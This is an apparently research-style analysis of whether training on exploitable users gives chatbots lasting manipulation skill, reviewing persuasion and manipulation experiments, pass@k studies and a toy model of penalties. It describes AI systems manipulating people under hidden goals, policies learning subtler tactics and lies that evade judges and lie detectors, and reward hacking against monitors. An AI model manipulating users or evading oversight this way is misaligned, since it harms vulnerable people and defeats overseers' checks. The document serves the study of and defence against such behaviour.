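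- **Explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against a policy, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- **No AI.** Participants turned over cards that argued mostly for one side.

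Conversations with the model lasted at least five exchanges. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if the participant began on the opposite side from the model or cards and crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if the participant began on the same side, or exactly in the middle, and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Participants could then act on their final view. The amounts below are for the US.

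| Domain | Decision | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Sign a petition | Donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Ask to consult a financial adviser | Stake an extra $1 bonus on the chosen split |
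| Health | Which of two food supplements to prefer | Agree to consult a health adviser | Give up some of the bonus for a trial supply |

The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards. They measured propensity by having a language-model judge check each of the model's replies for the eight manipulative cues described earlier, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. They did this only for the public policy conversations, because they had validated the judge only in that domain.

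### More tactics with little more success

The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies with explicit steering. It did so in 8.8% of replies with non-explicit steering, despite the instruction not to deceive. The most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt.

These are shares of replies, not conversations. If cues were spread randomly across replies, a conversation of five exchanges would contain at least one cue 84% of the time with explicit steering and 37% of the time without it, and the ratio between the conditions would shrink from about 3.4 to 2.3. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, so these figures are only illustrative, but an attempt rate is hard to interpret unless it specifies what counts as one attempt.

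The next table gives the share of participants who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between explicit and non-explicit steering.

| Outcome | Domain | Explicit | Non-explicit | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flipped | Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| | Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| | Health | 55%* | 41% | 46% |
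| Belief strengthened | Public policy | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| | Finance | 49%* | 42% | 17% |
| | Health | 59%* | 50% | 58% |
| Commitment in principle | Public policy | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| | Finance | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| | Health | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Commitment of money | Public policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| | Finance | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| | Health | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but made no significant difference to any outcome. If the cues had caused most of the persuasion, far more people should have changed their minds under explicit steering. Ordinary arguments, which the model used in both conditions, probably persuaded most of the people who did change their minds. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulation does not consistently predict its success.

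Akbulut and colleagues describe the model as most effective in finance and least effective in health, based on comparisons with the cards. Under explicit steering, the odds that a person's belief strengthened were almost five times as high as with the cards in finance (odds ratio 4.76), but practically the same in health (1.04). Yet the model strengthened a larger share of beliefs in health (59%) than in finance (49%). Its odds ratio was higher in finance because the cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs there, compared with 58% in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have appealed to people more because they were presented as reviews from other users.

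India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 country comparisons, but these comparisons pool all three conditions, including the one with no AI. They show that people in India responded differently to the experiments in general, but not necessarily that the model was better or worse at manipulating them.

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether individual cues were associated with changes in participants' beliefs or behaviour. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on their sources of information. No cue had a significant association with behaviour. The model may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting, so the results don't show that guilt backfires. The researchers also report no correction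 for testing many pairs of cues and outcomes, so some of the associations may be due to chance.

A smaller experiment points to the same conclusion. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss imaginary financial or emotional problems with one of three chatbots. The first was neutral, the second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option, and the third had that kind of goal and a set of established psychological tactics. On emotional problems, 42.3% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with the second chatbot and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. On financial problems, about 60% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with each of the manipulative chatbots.

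The tactics may have failed to help because people noticed them. In the financial conversations, 28.9% of participants who faced the extra tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose chatbot had only the hidden goal. The chatbot with only the hidden goal could also work out its own tactics, so the experiment doesn't show that tactics are useless. Both chatbots were good enough at manipulation to do harm, and giving one of them an explicit list of tactics added little.

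### What this means for the argument

The number of manipulative cues a policy uses can be a misleading measure of its skill. After exposure to exploitable users, a policy may use more cues without becoming more effective, and after a penalty it may use fewer but still change as many minds, perhaps by honest means. Premises 2 and 3 both concern skill, so a test of either has to measure the policy's effect on people.

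But the finding does not refute those premises. Explicit and non-explicit steering used the same model with the same skill, and only the instructions differed, so the result is not evidence about what happens to skill during training. It also doesn't show that cues make no difference. Explicit steering did at least slightly better before rounding in all 12 comparisons in the table, and the difference was significant in three. In public policy, 49% of beliefs flipped under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, but the statistical uncertainty runs from explicit steering doing about 3 points worse to doing 9 or 10 points better, so a moderate effect is possible.

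The biggest difficulty in measuring manipulation skill is that the outcome measures include honest persuasion. A participant who stopped supporting a policy because of a good argument counts the same as one who stopped because the model frightened them. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the measure "persuasive efficacy". The gap between explicit and non-explicit steering gives only a rough idea of what manipulation adds. In health, the share of beliefs that flipped was 14 percentage points higher under explicit steering, but participants also rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable and helpful. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on health topics made the model stick closely to the information in its prompt. The instruction to manipulate could have made it a livelier conversationalist, which may account for some of the 14 points.

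The judge that counted the cues is another source of uncertainty. It agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear-cut examples, but with human raters on only 57.3% of a harder set, made up largely of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Domain experts agreed with the judge more often than with those raters, but agreement was poor in both cases (0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the raters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The large gap between 30.3% and 8.8% would probably remain with a better judge. If a penalty taught a policy to manipulate in subtler ways, that change would be much harder to detect with a judge like this one.

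Simulated participants gave different results from real ones. When a language model played the participant, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose to 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% without it, but was 1.9% when the model being tested only had to help the participant decide. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the higher rates to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. They also note that they could prompt the model to act more adversarially because no real person was at risk. The attempt rate a developer measures with simulated users may therefore be well above the rate with real people.

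The stakes were low too. Participants risked a few dollars at most, and the researchers could not ethically do them real harm. King (2026) cautions in DeepMind's own summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in this setting does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. DeepMind is exploring ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence. Such conversations would be closer to the therapy conversations in which Williams and colleagues found the worst behaviour.

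Finally, Akbulut and colleagues tested a single finished model. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compared Gemini 3 Pro with earlier models and found that it was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without AI, but not significantly more effective than the earlier models. A developer could make the same comparison between stages of one training run: before exposure, after exposure and after the penalty. The developer would also need a copy trained without exploitable users. Each version would talk to randomly assigned people with the same length limits, once with instructions to manipulate and once with instructions to argue honestly. If the penalized version still gained more from manipulating than the copy trained without exploitable users, that would be good evidence that exposure had left it with extra skill.

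## Whether the training adds skill or releases what was there

A developer who makes that comparison may find that the therapy chatbot manipulates people more successfully after training with exploitable patients. The training may have taught it a new skill, such as how to win a lonely patient's trust, or may only have made it use an existing skill more often. The worry's second premise holds only if the training taught it a new skill.

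A tester can't distinguish these explanations by testing each version once. Suppose the original chatbot, when instructed to talk a patient into drinking, produces a highly manipulative reply once in 50 attempts, and the trained chatbot produces the same reply in half of its attempts. The trained version would look 25 times as skilful, but a tester who let the original try a few hundred times would almost certainly see that reply too.

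### Counting attempts

Researchers use a measure called pass@k for this purpose. It is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the original chatbot, p is 0.02, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@200 is 98%. The trained chatbot scores 50% and practically 100%, so the gap shrinks from 48 points to 2. The scores converge like this as k grows if training only makes good attempts more frequent, but a gap remains at any k if training lets the chatbot succeed at tasks on which the original always fails.

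Testers do not know p. They run n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate how often a random draw of k attempts from those n would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One success in 64 attempts gives a pass@1 of 1.6%, a pass@32 of 50% and a pass@64 of 100%.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once, given unlimited attempts. Training expands the boundary if the trained model can solve a problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. If both models can solve the problem and the trained one does so more reliably, training has improved only efficiency.

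They also limit how many times the model may interact with its surroundings within one attempt. They call this limit T and the combined measure PASS@(k,T). In one of their examples, the model must find the nationality of a film's director. A model that may search only once per attempt cannot answer, however many attempts it gets, because it must find out who the director is before it can look up the nationality. Conversations can have the same structure. A chatbot cannot exploit a patient's particular fear in its first message if the patient has not mentioned it yet.

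The boundary depends on how many attempts the model gets. A language model gives almost any reply some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts nearly every problem would fall inside it. Zhai and colleagues stop at 64 attempts, so a problem "outside" the boundary is one the model failed 64 times.

A model that is skilled at manipulation but rarely attempts it can also score low on this measure. A safety-trained chatbot that attempts manipulation in one conversation in 1,000, and succeeds in half of those attempts, has a pass@64 of about 3%, but its pass@1 might be 50% if it obeyed an instruction to manipulate. The pass@k studies below avoid this problem because they test search, tool use and mathematics, which a model has no reason to refuse. Because they don't test manipulation, they apply to it only by analogy.

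### Evidence from search and mathematics

Zhai and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to answer questions by searching a short list of paragraphs. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers, and another to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions. The table shows how many test problems, out of 100 of each type, each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. The last two columns compare the reinforcement learning copy with the original model.

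| Problem type | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two linked searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On linked searches, where the second query depends on the result of the first, the model trained with reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the original on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%). The two were level at around four attempts, and the trained model was four points ahead at 64. If training had only made existing successes more frequent, its lead should have been largest at one attempt and shrunk with more attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model can do.

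The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If training made no difference and each of the six problems that became solvable or unsolvable was equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Three mathematics problems also became solvable and three became unsolvable, although the training contained no mathematics. The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is stronger. On linked searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning could solve nine problems that the model trained by imitation could not, and the reverse was true of only one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Imitation also made the model's searches much less varied. The original model tried about 40 different sequences of searches per problem, the model trained by imitation about 15, and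 the model trained by reinforcement learning about 46.

Even Zhai and colleagues' explanation is closer to release than to new learning. They think reinforcement learning made the model more likely to use strategies the original model already used, and mainly improved how it put together what it had found. On this account, the set of strategies hardly grew, but some that had been too rare to succeed within 64 attempts became common enough to do so.

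*KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks, has stronger evidence of new capability. Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to write reports from biomedical abstracts. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the better of two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of 16 by the original. The researchers trained another copy on questions that require narrowing many candidates down to one. The original had failed some of these questions in all 16 attempts. The researchers left those questions out of the training, yet the trained copy answered 37.2% of them correctly at least once.

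Sixteen attempts is a small sample, though. A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time, and a fresh set of 16 will then include at least one success 56% of the time without any training. Some of the 37.2% is probably due to this kind of luck.

On mathematics, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found no such expansion from ordinary reinforcement learning. It changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 points across five models. They blame a gap in the learning signal. Many algorithms judge an attempt by comparing its reward r with the average reward r̄ of a group of attempts at the same problem:

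A = (r − r̄) / (s + ε)

Here s measures how much the rewards vary, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt at a problem fails, every r equals r̄ and A is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems it cannot yet solve. Cai and colleagues addressed this by training the model on 20 worked solutions per round from a teacher, for problems near the limit of the model's ability. They then resumed reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the original models' average.

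The training loop that Williams and colleagues used largely avoids this problem, because it rewards the best replies even in a poor batch. That favours the view that exposure adds skill. But the policy learns only as much skill as it needs to influence its users, and patients who have already decided to drink take little skill to influence. It would learn more from patients who resist clumsy pressure but give way to a well-chosen approach.

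### Training a small model to persuade

In the closest experiment on persuasion itself, Cheng and You (2025, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with only 3 billion parameters, to change the opinions of a simulated listener.

The experiment draws on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics in which a sender influences a rational receiver by choosing what information to reveal. For example, a car dealer has 100 cars, 30 of them sound, and customers buy a car only if the chance that it is sound is at least half. He sells 30 cars if he reveals the condition of every car, and none if he reveals nothing. But if he puts a "recommended" sticker on the 30 sound cars and on 30 faulty ones, he sells 60, because even customers who know what he is doing will buy a car that has a half chance of being sound. The theory therefore predicts that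 a skilled sender will often reveal part of the truth.

Cheng and You took about 2,700 claims from collections of human debates. The model argued for a claim, and the listener chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The reward was how far the listener moved toward support. In training, the listener was always Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but in testing they also used two models from other companies. They tried two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, which differ mainly in how they estimate whether a message did better than expected. The table gives the average shift on the seven-point scale after three rounds of argument. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, was not trained on the task.

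| Listener | 3B model before training | After PPO | After GRPO | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

Training nearly doubled the shift in the listener that the model had practised on. The gains carried over to both new listeners, so the model learned more than how to exploit one listener. In absolute terms, the gain was larger with Mistral than with Llama.

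But the results depended a good deal on which model was being persuaded. The untrained 3B model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama, so almost any model seems able to shift Mistral's opinion. With Llama, which was harder to persuade, training closed only 16% of the gap to DeepSeek-R1. It brought the 3B model to roughly the level of an untrained 8B model from the same family, which scored 0.42, while GPT-4o scored 0.62 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.04. General-purpose models that had never trained in Cheng and You's environment were thus far more persuasive than a small model trained extensively in it. This fits the reply that most persuasive skill comes from other sources, such as a model's general ability and the text it learned from.

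The experiment leaves open whether the 3B model gained new skill or training released skill it already had. Cheng and You report average shifts and do not check whether the original model's best attempt out of many would have matched the trained model. They also did not train manipulation. Their framework is about truthful persuasion, and the tactics that models of all sizes used most were citing evidence, establishing credibility and stressing the impact of a decision.

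### Picking the best of twelve replies

A model can fail to persuade because it cannot write good replies or because it cannot pick out the good ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three studies with 76,977 British participants in total, includes an experiment that helps to separate these causes. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to change people's political opinions, and used them to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and this reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect.

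Selection made two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, 2.32 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. The smaller model rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. Imitation also did badly in the search experiment by Zhai and colleagues, though the two tasks are very different.

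Selecting the better replies from a dozen tries does not change the chatbot, which wrote them all. For single replies, this is good evidence that training releases skill the chatbot already had. Training it to choose such replies on its own would make it more persuasive without teaching it to write anything new.

Commercial frontier models gained less, about 0.63 points on average. A rough formula shows why this might happen:

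gain ≈ ρ × s × e

Here s is the spread in persuasiveness among the candidate replies, ρ is how closely the reward model's predictions match people's real reactions, and e is how far the best of k candidates typically stands above the average. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, e is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, so extra candidates soon add little. The researchers suggest that frontier models give more consistent replies, which would make s small. If so, selection, or training that works like selection, has less persuasiveness to release in those models.

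The experiment is consistent with practice adding skill. The chatbot could write the better replies, but the knowledge of which ones would work came from tens of thousands of conversations with real people. A policy trained on users' reactions has to learn this itself. If it succeeds, it will persuade better when it tries, which is a gain in skill even if it could have written each of its replies before training.

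Whether something was "within reach" also depends on whether one means a single reply or a whole conversation. Participants' conversations averaged seven turns. If the chatbot had picked at random from 12 candidate replies at each turn, it would have matched the reward model's choice in all seven turns about once in 36 million conversations. Training that makes good replies only moderately more likely at every turn can therefore produce whole conversations that the original model would not have had in any realistic number of attempts.

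### Persuading without special training

Frontier models are already highly persuasive without such practice. In experiments published in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with several groups of people. On political questions, the models shifted opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat elite debaters, as described earlier. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

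The researchers prompted these models but did not train them to persuade. The models' advantage on political questions came mostly from the amount of information they delivered. Without restrictions, they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Limits on length and speed reduced that to about 12 and erased their lead over coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and humans.

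Some persuasive skill may still come from training that developers do not disclose. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, GPT-4o's March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so the gain could have come from further training on user feedback or from something else.

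These results support the reply that the skill predates any training with exploitable users, but only for persuasion by argument. Making 37 claims in fifteen minutes has little to do with gaining power over a dependent patient. A willingness to deceive does not seem to explain the models' persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports that Llama-3.1-405B made more inaccurate claims when told to use fabricated information, but was no more persuasive. Frontier models may be equally good at manipulation without practice, but these experiments cannot establish that because the models mostly argued from facts.

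### Tricks that work only on a simulator

User-simulator hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw that the simulated user has and real people lack. It would raise a policy's success rate in simulation without making the policy more dangerous.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) designed the training tasks in *LOGIGEN* with a similar risk in mind. They train AI agents to handle requests by changing records in a database under a company's rules. They warn that if a language model judges the result, an agent may learn to hold convincing conversations without making the right change, so they use a program to compare the final database with the correct one. After training on these tasks, a 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in 79.5% of cases on a standard test of such agents, up from 40.7%.

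Checking the database stops an agent from talking a judge into a good score, but it may not stop the agent from exploiting a simulated customer. Suppose the right outcome is an exchange that the customer must approve, and the simulated customer approves anything when asked a third time. The agent could then earn full reward by nagging, because the database would be correct. The therapy example has no database to check.

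Some of what a policy learns from exploitable users must be hacking of this kind. The policy that targeted patients by their favourite colour had learned a rule that would be worthless with real patients. But Cheng and You's results show that gains can persist when the listener changes, and El and Zou found that their trained advertisement writer also did better with real people.

Neither result settles whether training adds manipulation skill or releases what was there. Cheng and You's three listeners are all language models of similar size, and may share weaknesses that people lack, such as going along with whatever they read last. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to assess the listener's reactions in 149 conversations, and concluded that the listener had changed its mind in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This makes the listener more plausible, but the participants only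 read the conversations, and the model never tried to persuade them. El and Zou's participants had little at stake, since they were choosing between advertisements.

Simulated users can also share real people's weaknesses, since language models learned to play people from text that people wrote. People do sometimes give in on the third request, so a trick that starts as user-simulator hacking may also work on a tired or lonely person. The best check is to test the policy on simulated users from other developers and then, where it is ethical, on people. Any improvement that disappears in these tests is of little use to anyone who later tries to bring out the skill.

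### Which parts of the skill exposure could add

Training with exploitable users probably adds little to a model's ability to recognize vulnerable people when the signs are explicit, since a model that can play a gullible patient can presumably recognize a description of one. The policies that Williams and colleagues trained learned which signs predicted reward, but anyone could supply that knowledge by specifying in a prompt whom to target.

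Knowing more about a person may also help less than people often assume. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, giving models or the reward model personal information about participants added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point. The researchers did not seek out vulnerable participants, so tailoring might matter far more with someone who depends on the chatbot. Practice could also help when vulnerability shows only in how a person responds, because a policy might learn to ask questions that reveal it, such as whether the patient has anyone else to talk to.

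Models have more to learn about choosing a tactic, because they do not reliably pick the most effective one by themselves. In the same study, models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 2.29 points more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, were less persuasive than those given the plain instruction. The reward model's success also suggests that models can often write a better reply than the one they would have sent.

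A policy could learn to choose tactics better from users' reactions if the users react as people do. Exploitable patients would teach it a narrow version of this skill, since flattery and encouragement work on them almost every time. If a short instruction brings out the same tactic, the model had the skill before this training, and a copy not trained with exploitable users would respond to the instruction too.

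Training could plausibly add most to a model's ability to sustain manipulation over many turns. The calculation about matching the reward model's choices shows that a model can be capable of each right reply and still almost never produce the whole sequence. The evidence that training helps with longer sequences is mixed. For Cheng and You's model, training added more over three rounds than in a single message when the listener was Llama or Mistral, but about the same when it was Qwen. In Zhai and colleagues' search experiments, both the original model and the one trained by reinforcement learning stopped benefiting from extra searches after two, probably because the questions needed only two. The conversations in Williams and colleagues' main experiments were short, so they gave the policies almost no practice at sustaining manipulation.

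An experiment in *KARL* suggests how to test whether training adds skill. The model had to condense its search history whenever the history grew too long. When the researchers gave that job to the trained model and left the searching to the original, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.54, which showed that training had improved this ability. A developer could likewise divide a long conversation with a simulated patient. The policy trained on exploitable patients would conduct the first five turns and the original model the next five, both under instructions to manipulate, and other conversations would reverse the order. If patients gave in more often when the trained policy went first, training would have taught it to use early turns to make patients easier to manipulate later. A test of single replies would miss this skill.

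## How a penalty acts on propensity and on skill

A developer who sees a chatbot exploiting gullible patients will want to penalize that behavior, whether exposure to such patients added the skill or the chatbot already had it. The worry's third premise is that the penalty lowers the chatbot's propensity to manipulate but leaves its skill intact. A small illustrative mathematical model can show when to expect that, though it is far simpler than any real chatbot and its figures are invented.

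### A policy with two adjustable numbers

This policy has two parameters, while a real one has billions. The parameter θ sets how often the policy attempts manipulation, and φ sets which tactics it uses when it does.

- The policy attempts manipulation with probability g = σ(θ), where σ is again an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.
- An attempt succeeds with probability s(φ), and success earns R from the patient.
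- The judge catches an attempt with probability d(φ), whether or not it succeeds, and deducts c.
- An honest reply earns b.

The average reward is therefore:

J = g(sR − dc) + (1 − g)b

Training changes each number in the direction that raises J, by an amount proportional to the slope of J:

∂J/∂θ = g(1 − g)(sR − dc − b)

∂J/∂φ = g(Rs′ − cd′)

In this model, g is the policy's propensity and s is its skill, while s′ and d′ are the rates at which the chances of success and of being caught change with φ. The slope for propensity depends on whether an attempt earns more than an honest reply. The slope for skill depends on which tactics earn more than others, and it approaches zero as attempts become rare.

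### When manipulation pays

Attempts become more frequent when d is below (sR − b)/c. With R = 1, c = 2 and b = 0, a policy that succeeds in half its attempts gains from manipulation if the judge catches fewer than 25% of them. If it succeeds in 90%, it gains up to a detection rate of 45%. A judge that catches 30% of attempts would therefore deter the less skilled policy but not the more skilled one, so a penalty is less effective if the policy has already practiced manipulating. Raising the reward for honesty makes the penalty more effective. If b were 0.4, the two thresholds would fall to 5% and 25%.

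Experiments on related behaviour suggest that such thresholds exist. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of models that cheat on coding tasks, reports that strong penalties suppressed the cheating and weak ones did not. But the threshold can be far from the one calculated from the payoffs. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) valued an undetected lie at 2, a truthful answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. With these values, lying should score higher on average than telling the truth only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. One of their training methods produced policies that lied most of the time even when the detection rate was well over a third, up to about 70%. That rate was measured on lies in a prepared dataset, and the policies had learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

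Deleting manipulative conversations works differently from deducting points. Suppose that the judge removes every conversation it catches, and that training compares each remaining reply with the average of those that remain. If success and detection are independent, the change in θ is then proportional to:

g(1 − g)(1 − d)(sR − b)

When a judge deletes manipulative conversations instead of deducting reward for them, its detection rate doesn't affect whether manipulation spreads, unless it catches every attempt. If manipulation earns more reward than honesty, deleting 95% of manipulative conversations slows the spread to about a twentieth of its speed but does not reverse it, while a deduction can.

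### What the policy still learns from penalized attempts

The slope for φ is proportional to g, so a policy that manipulates in 60% of conversations gets 60 times as much practice as one that does so in 1%. With R = 1 and c = 2, an attempt that pleases the patient but gets caught scores −1, while one that fails and gets caught scores −2. Both scores discourage manipulation, but the difference between them still favours the more effective tactic. A larger penalty would not change that difference, because it lowers both scores equally. A developer could remove the difference by giving the same low score to every conversation in which manipulation is caught, whether or not it pleased the patient.

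The penalty affects the choice of tactics only if some are easier to catch than others. Suppose a small change in φ raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of being caught by 5. The policy gains 0.05 from the extra success and 0.10 from being caught less often, so two-thirds of its incentive to change comes from evading the judge. When Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about bookings, their policy similarly moved to the subtler tactic of steering users away from booking.

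A penalty can also make the policy's attempts less effective. If the more effective tactic is 5 points easier to catch, switching to it gains 0.05 and loses 0.10, so training pushes the policy towards weaker tactics. The policy may still be able to use the stronger tactics if asked, but a model with a single number for tactics cannot represent this.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared realistic monitors with artificial ones that made random errors. Random errors give a policy no pattern to exploit, which corresponds to d′ = 0. The artificial monitors suppressed cheating on coding problems as well as or better than realistic monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. For a developer choosing a judge, the predictability of the judge's mistakes may therefore matter more than their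 number.

### Starting the penalty early or late

A policy rarely attempts manipulation at the start of training, and a penalty in force from then on makes attempts even rarer, but the decline slows over time. When the attempt rate g is small, it falls at a rate roughly proportional to g², so each halving takes about twice as long as the one before.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, observed a slowdown of this kind in a toy experiment. They trained a very small language model to complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or pieces of words). Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the exact probability that one contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then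 hardly at all, because the model rarely produced the outputs it was being trained to avoid. Zhao and colleagues got the probability much lower by training a second model to find bad outputs and then making the first model less likely to produce them. Applied to manipulation, a method like this would penalize tactics that the policy almost never tries, without rewarding the policy for trying them.

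A penalty introduced late acts on a policy that already manipulates often and well. If the policy manipulates in 98% of conversations, g(1 − g) is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 at an attempt rate of 50%, so the penalty takes effect slowly. Meanwhile, the policy keeps practising manipulation at almost the full rate, and any reward for evading the judge has its greatest influence. Once attempts become rare, φ stops changing, and nothing in the second slope returns it to its value before exposure.

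The slow start has a more general explanation. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that a policy learns almost nothing from a prompt when nearly all its likely replies earn similar rewards, even if those rewards are poor. They note that this can happen when a developer tries to reverse an existing behaviour. Training on written examples of good replies can avoid this problem, because the policy doesn't have to produce a good reply before learning from one. Honest example replies might therefore help a late penalty take effect.

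Timing also affects what replaces a penalized tactic. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics only by making their wrong answers less likely. The models improved, and their chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts matched or exceeded that of the original models. Zhu and colleagues explain that penalizing a reply shifts probability to alternatives in proportion to the probability the model already assigns them, so it mostly refines the model's existing knowledge.

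Suppose a policy chooses among honesty, blatant manipulation and subtle manipulation, and the judge penalizes one blatant reply. The table shows the effect of one large update of the kind Zhu and colleagues describe.

| When the penalty arrives | Honest | Blatant | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90.0% → 90.9% | 7.0% → 6.2% | 3.0% → 2.9% |
| Late | 10.0% → 11.3% | 60.0% → 50.4% | 30.0% → 38.3% |

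When a penalty makes blatant manipulation less likely early in training, all the lost probability shifts to honest responses. Late in training, most of it shifts to subtle manipulation, because that has become the policy's main alternative. Further penalties could also suppress subtle manipulation, but only if the judge detects it.

### Comparing replies in groups

Algorithms that compare each reply with the average of a group, like those in Cai and colleagues' account, learn nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. Developers often add a term that keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself, and *ExTra* (2026) notes that this term may still influence the policy when the rewards are identical. The term pulls the policy back towards its original behaviour if the copy was made before exposure, but helps to preserve what exposure taught if the copy was made afterwards.

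The chance that a group of n replies contains no manipulation is:

(1 − g)^n

If a policy attempts manipulation in 1% of its replies, a group of eight replies has a 92% chance of containing no attempt. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is over 99%. Honest replies in such a group may still earn different ratings, and the policy will learn from those differences. But the group contains no contrast between manipulation and honesty, or between one manipulative tactic and another, so comparing its replies neither trains nor erases the policy's manipulation skill. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to explain why training can stall when a model almost always fails.

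A single manipulative reply among seven honest ones gives the policy a contrast to learn from but teaches it little about what works. Suppose the honest replies all earn the same reward and the manipulative one earns less. Algorithms that divide each reply's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards will then score the manipulative reply −√7, or about −2.65, whether it earned slightly less or far less. The policy therefore learns to avoid the reply without learning how well it worked on the patient.

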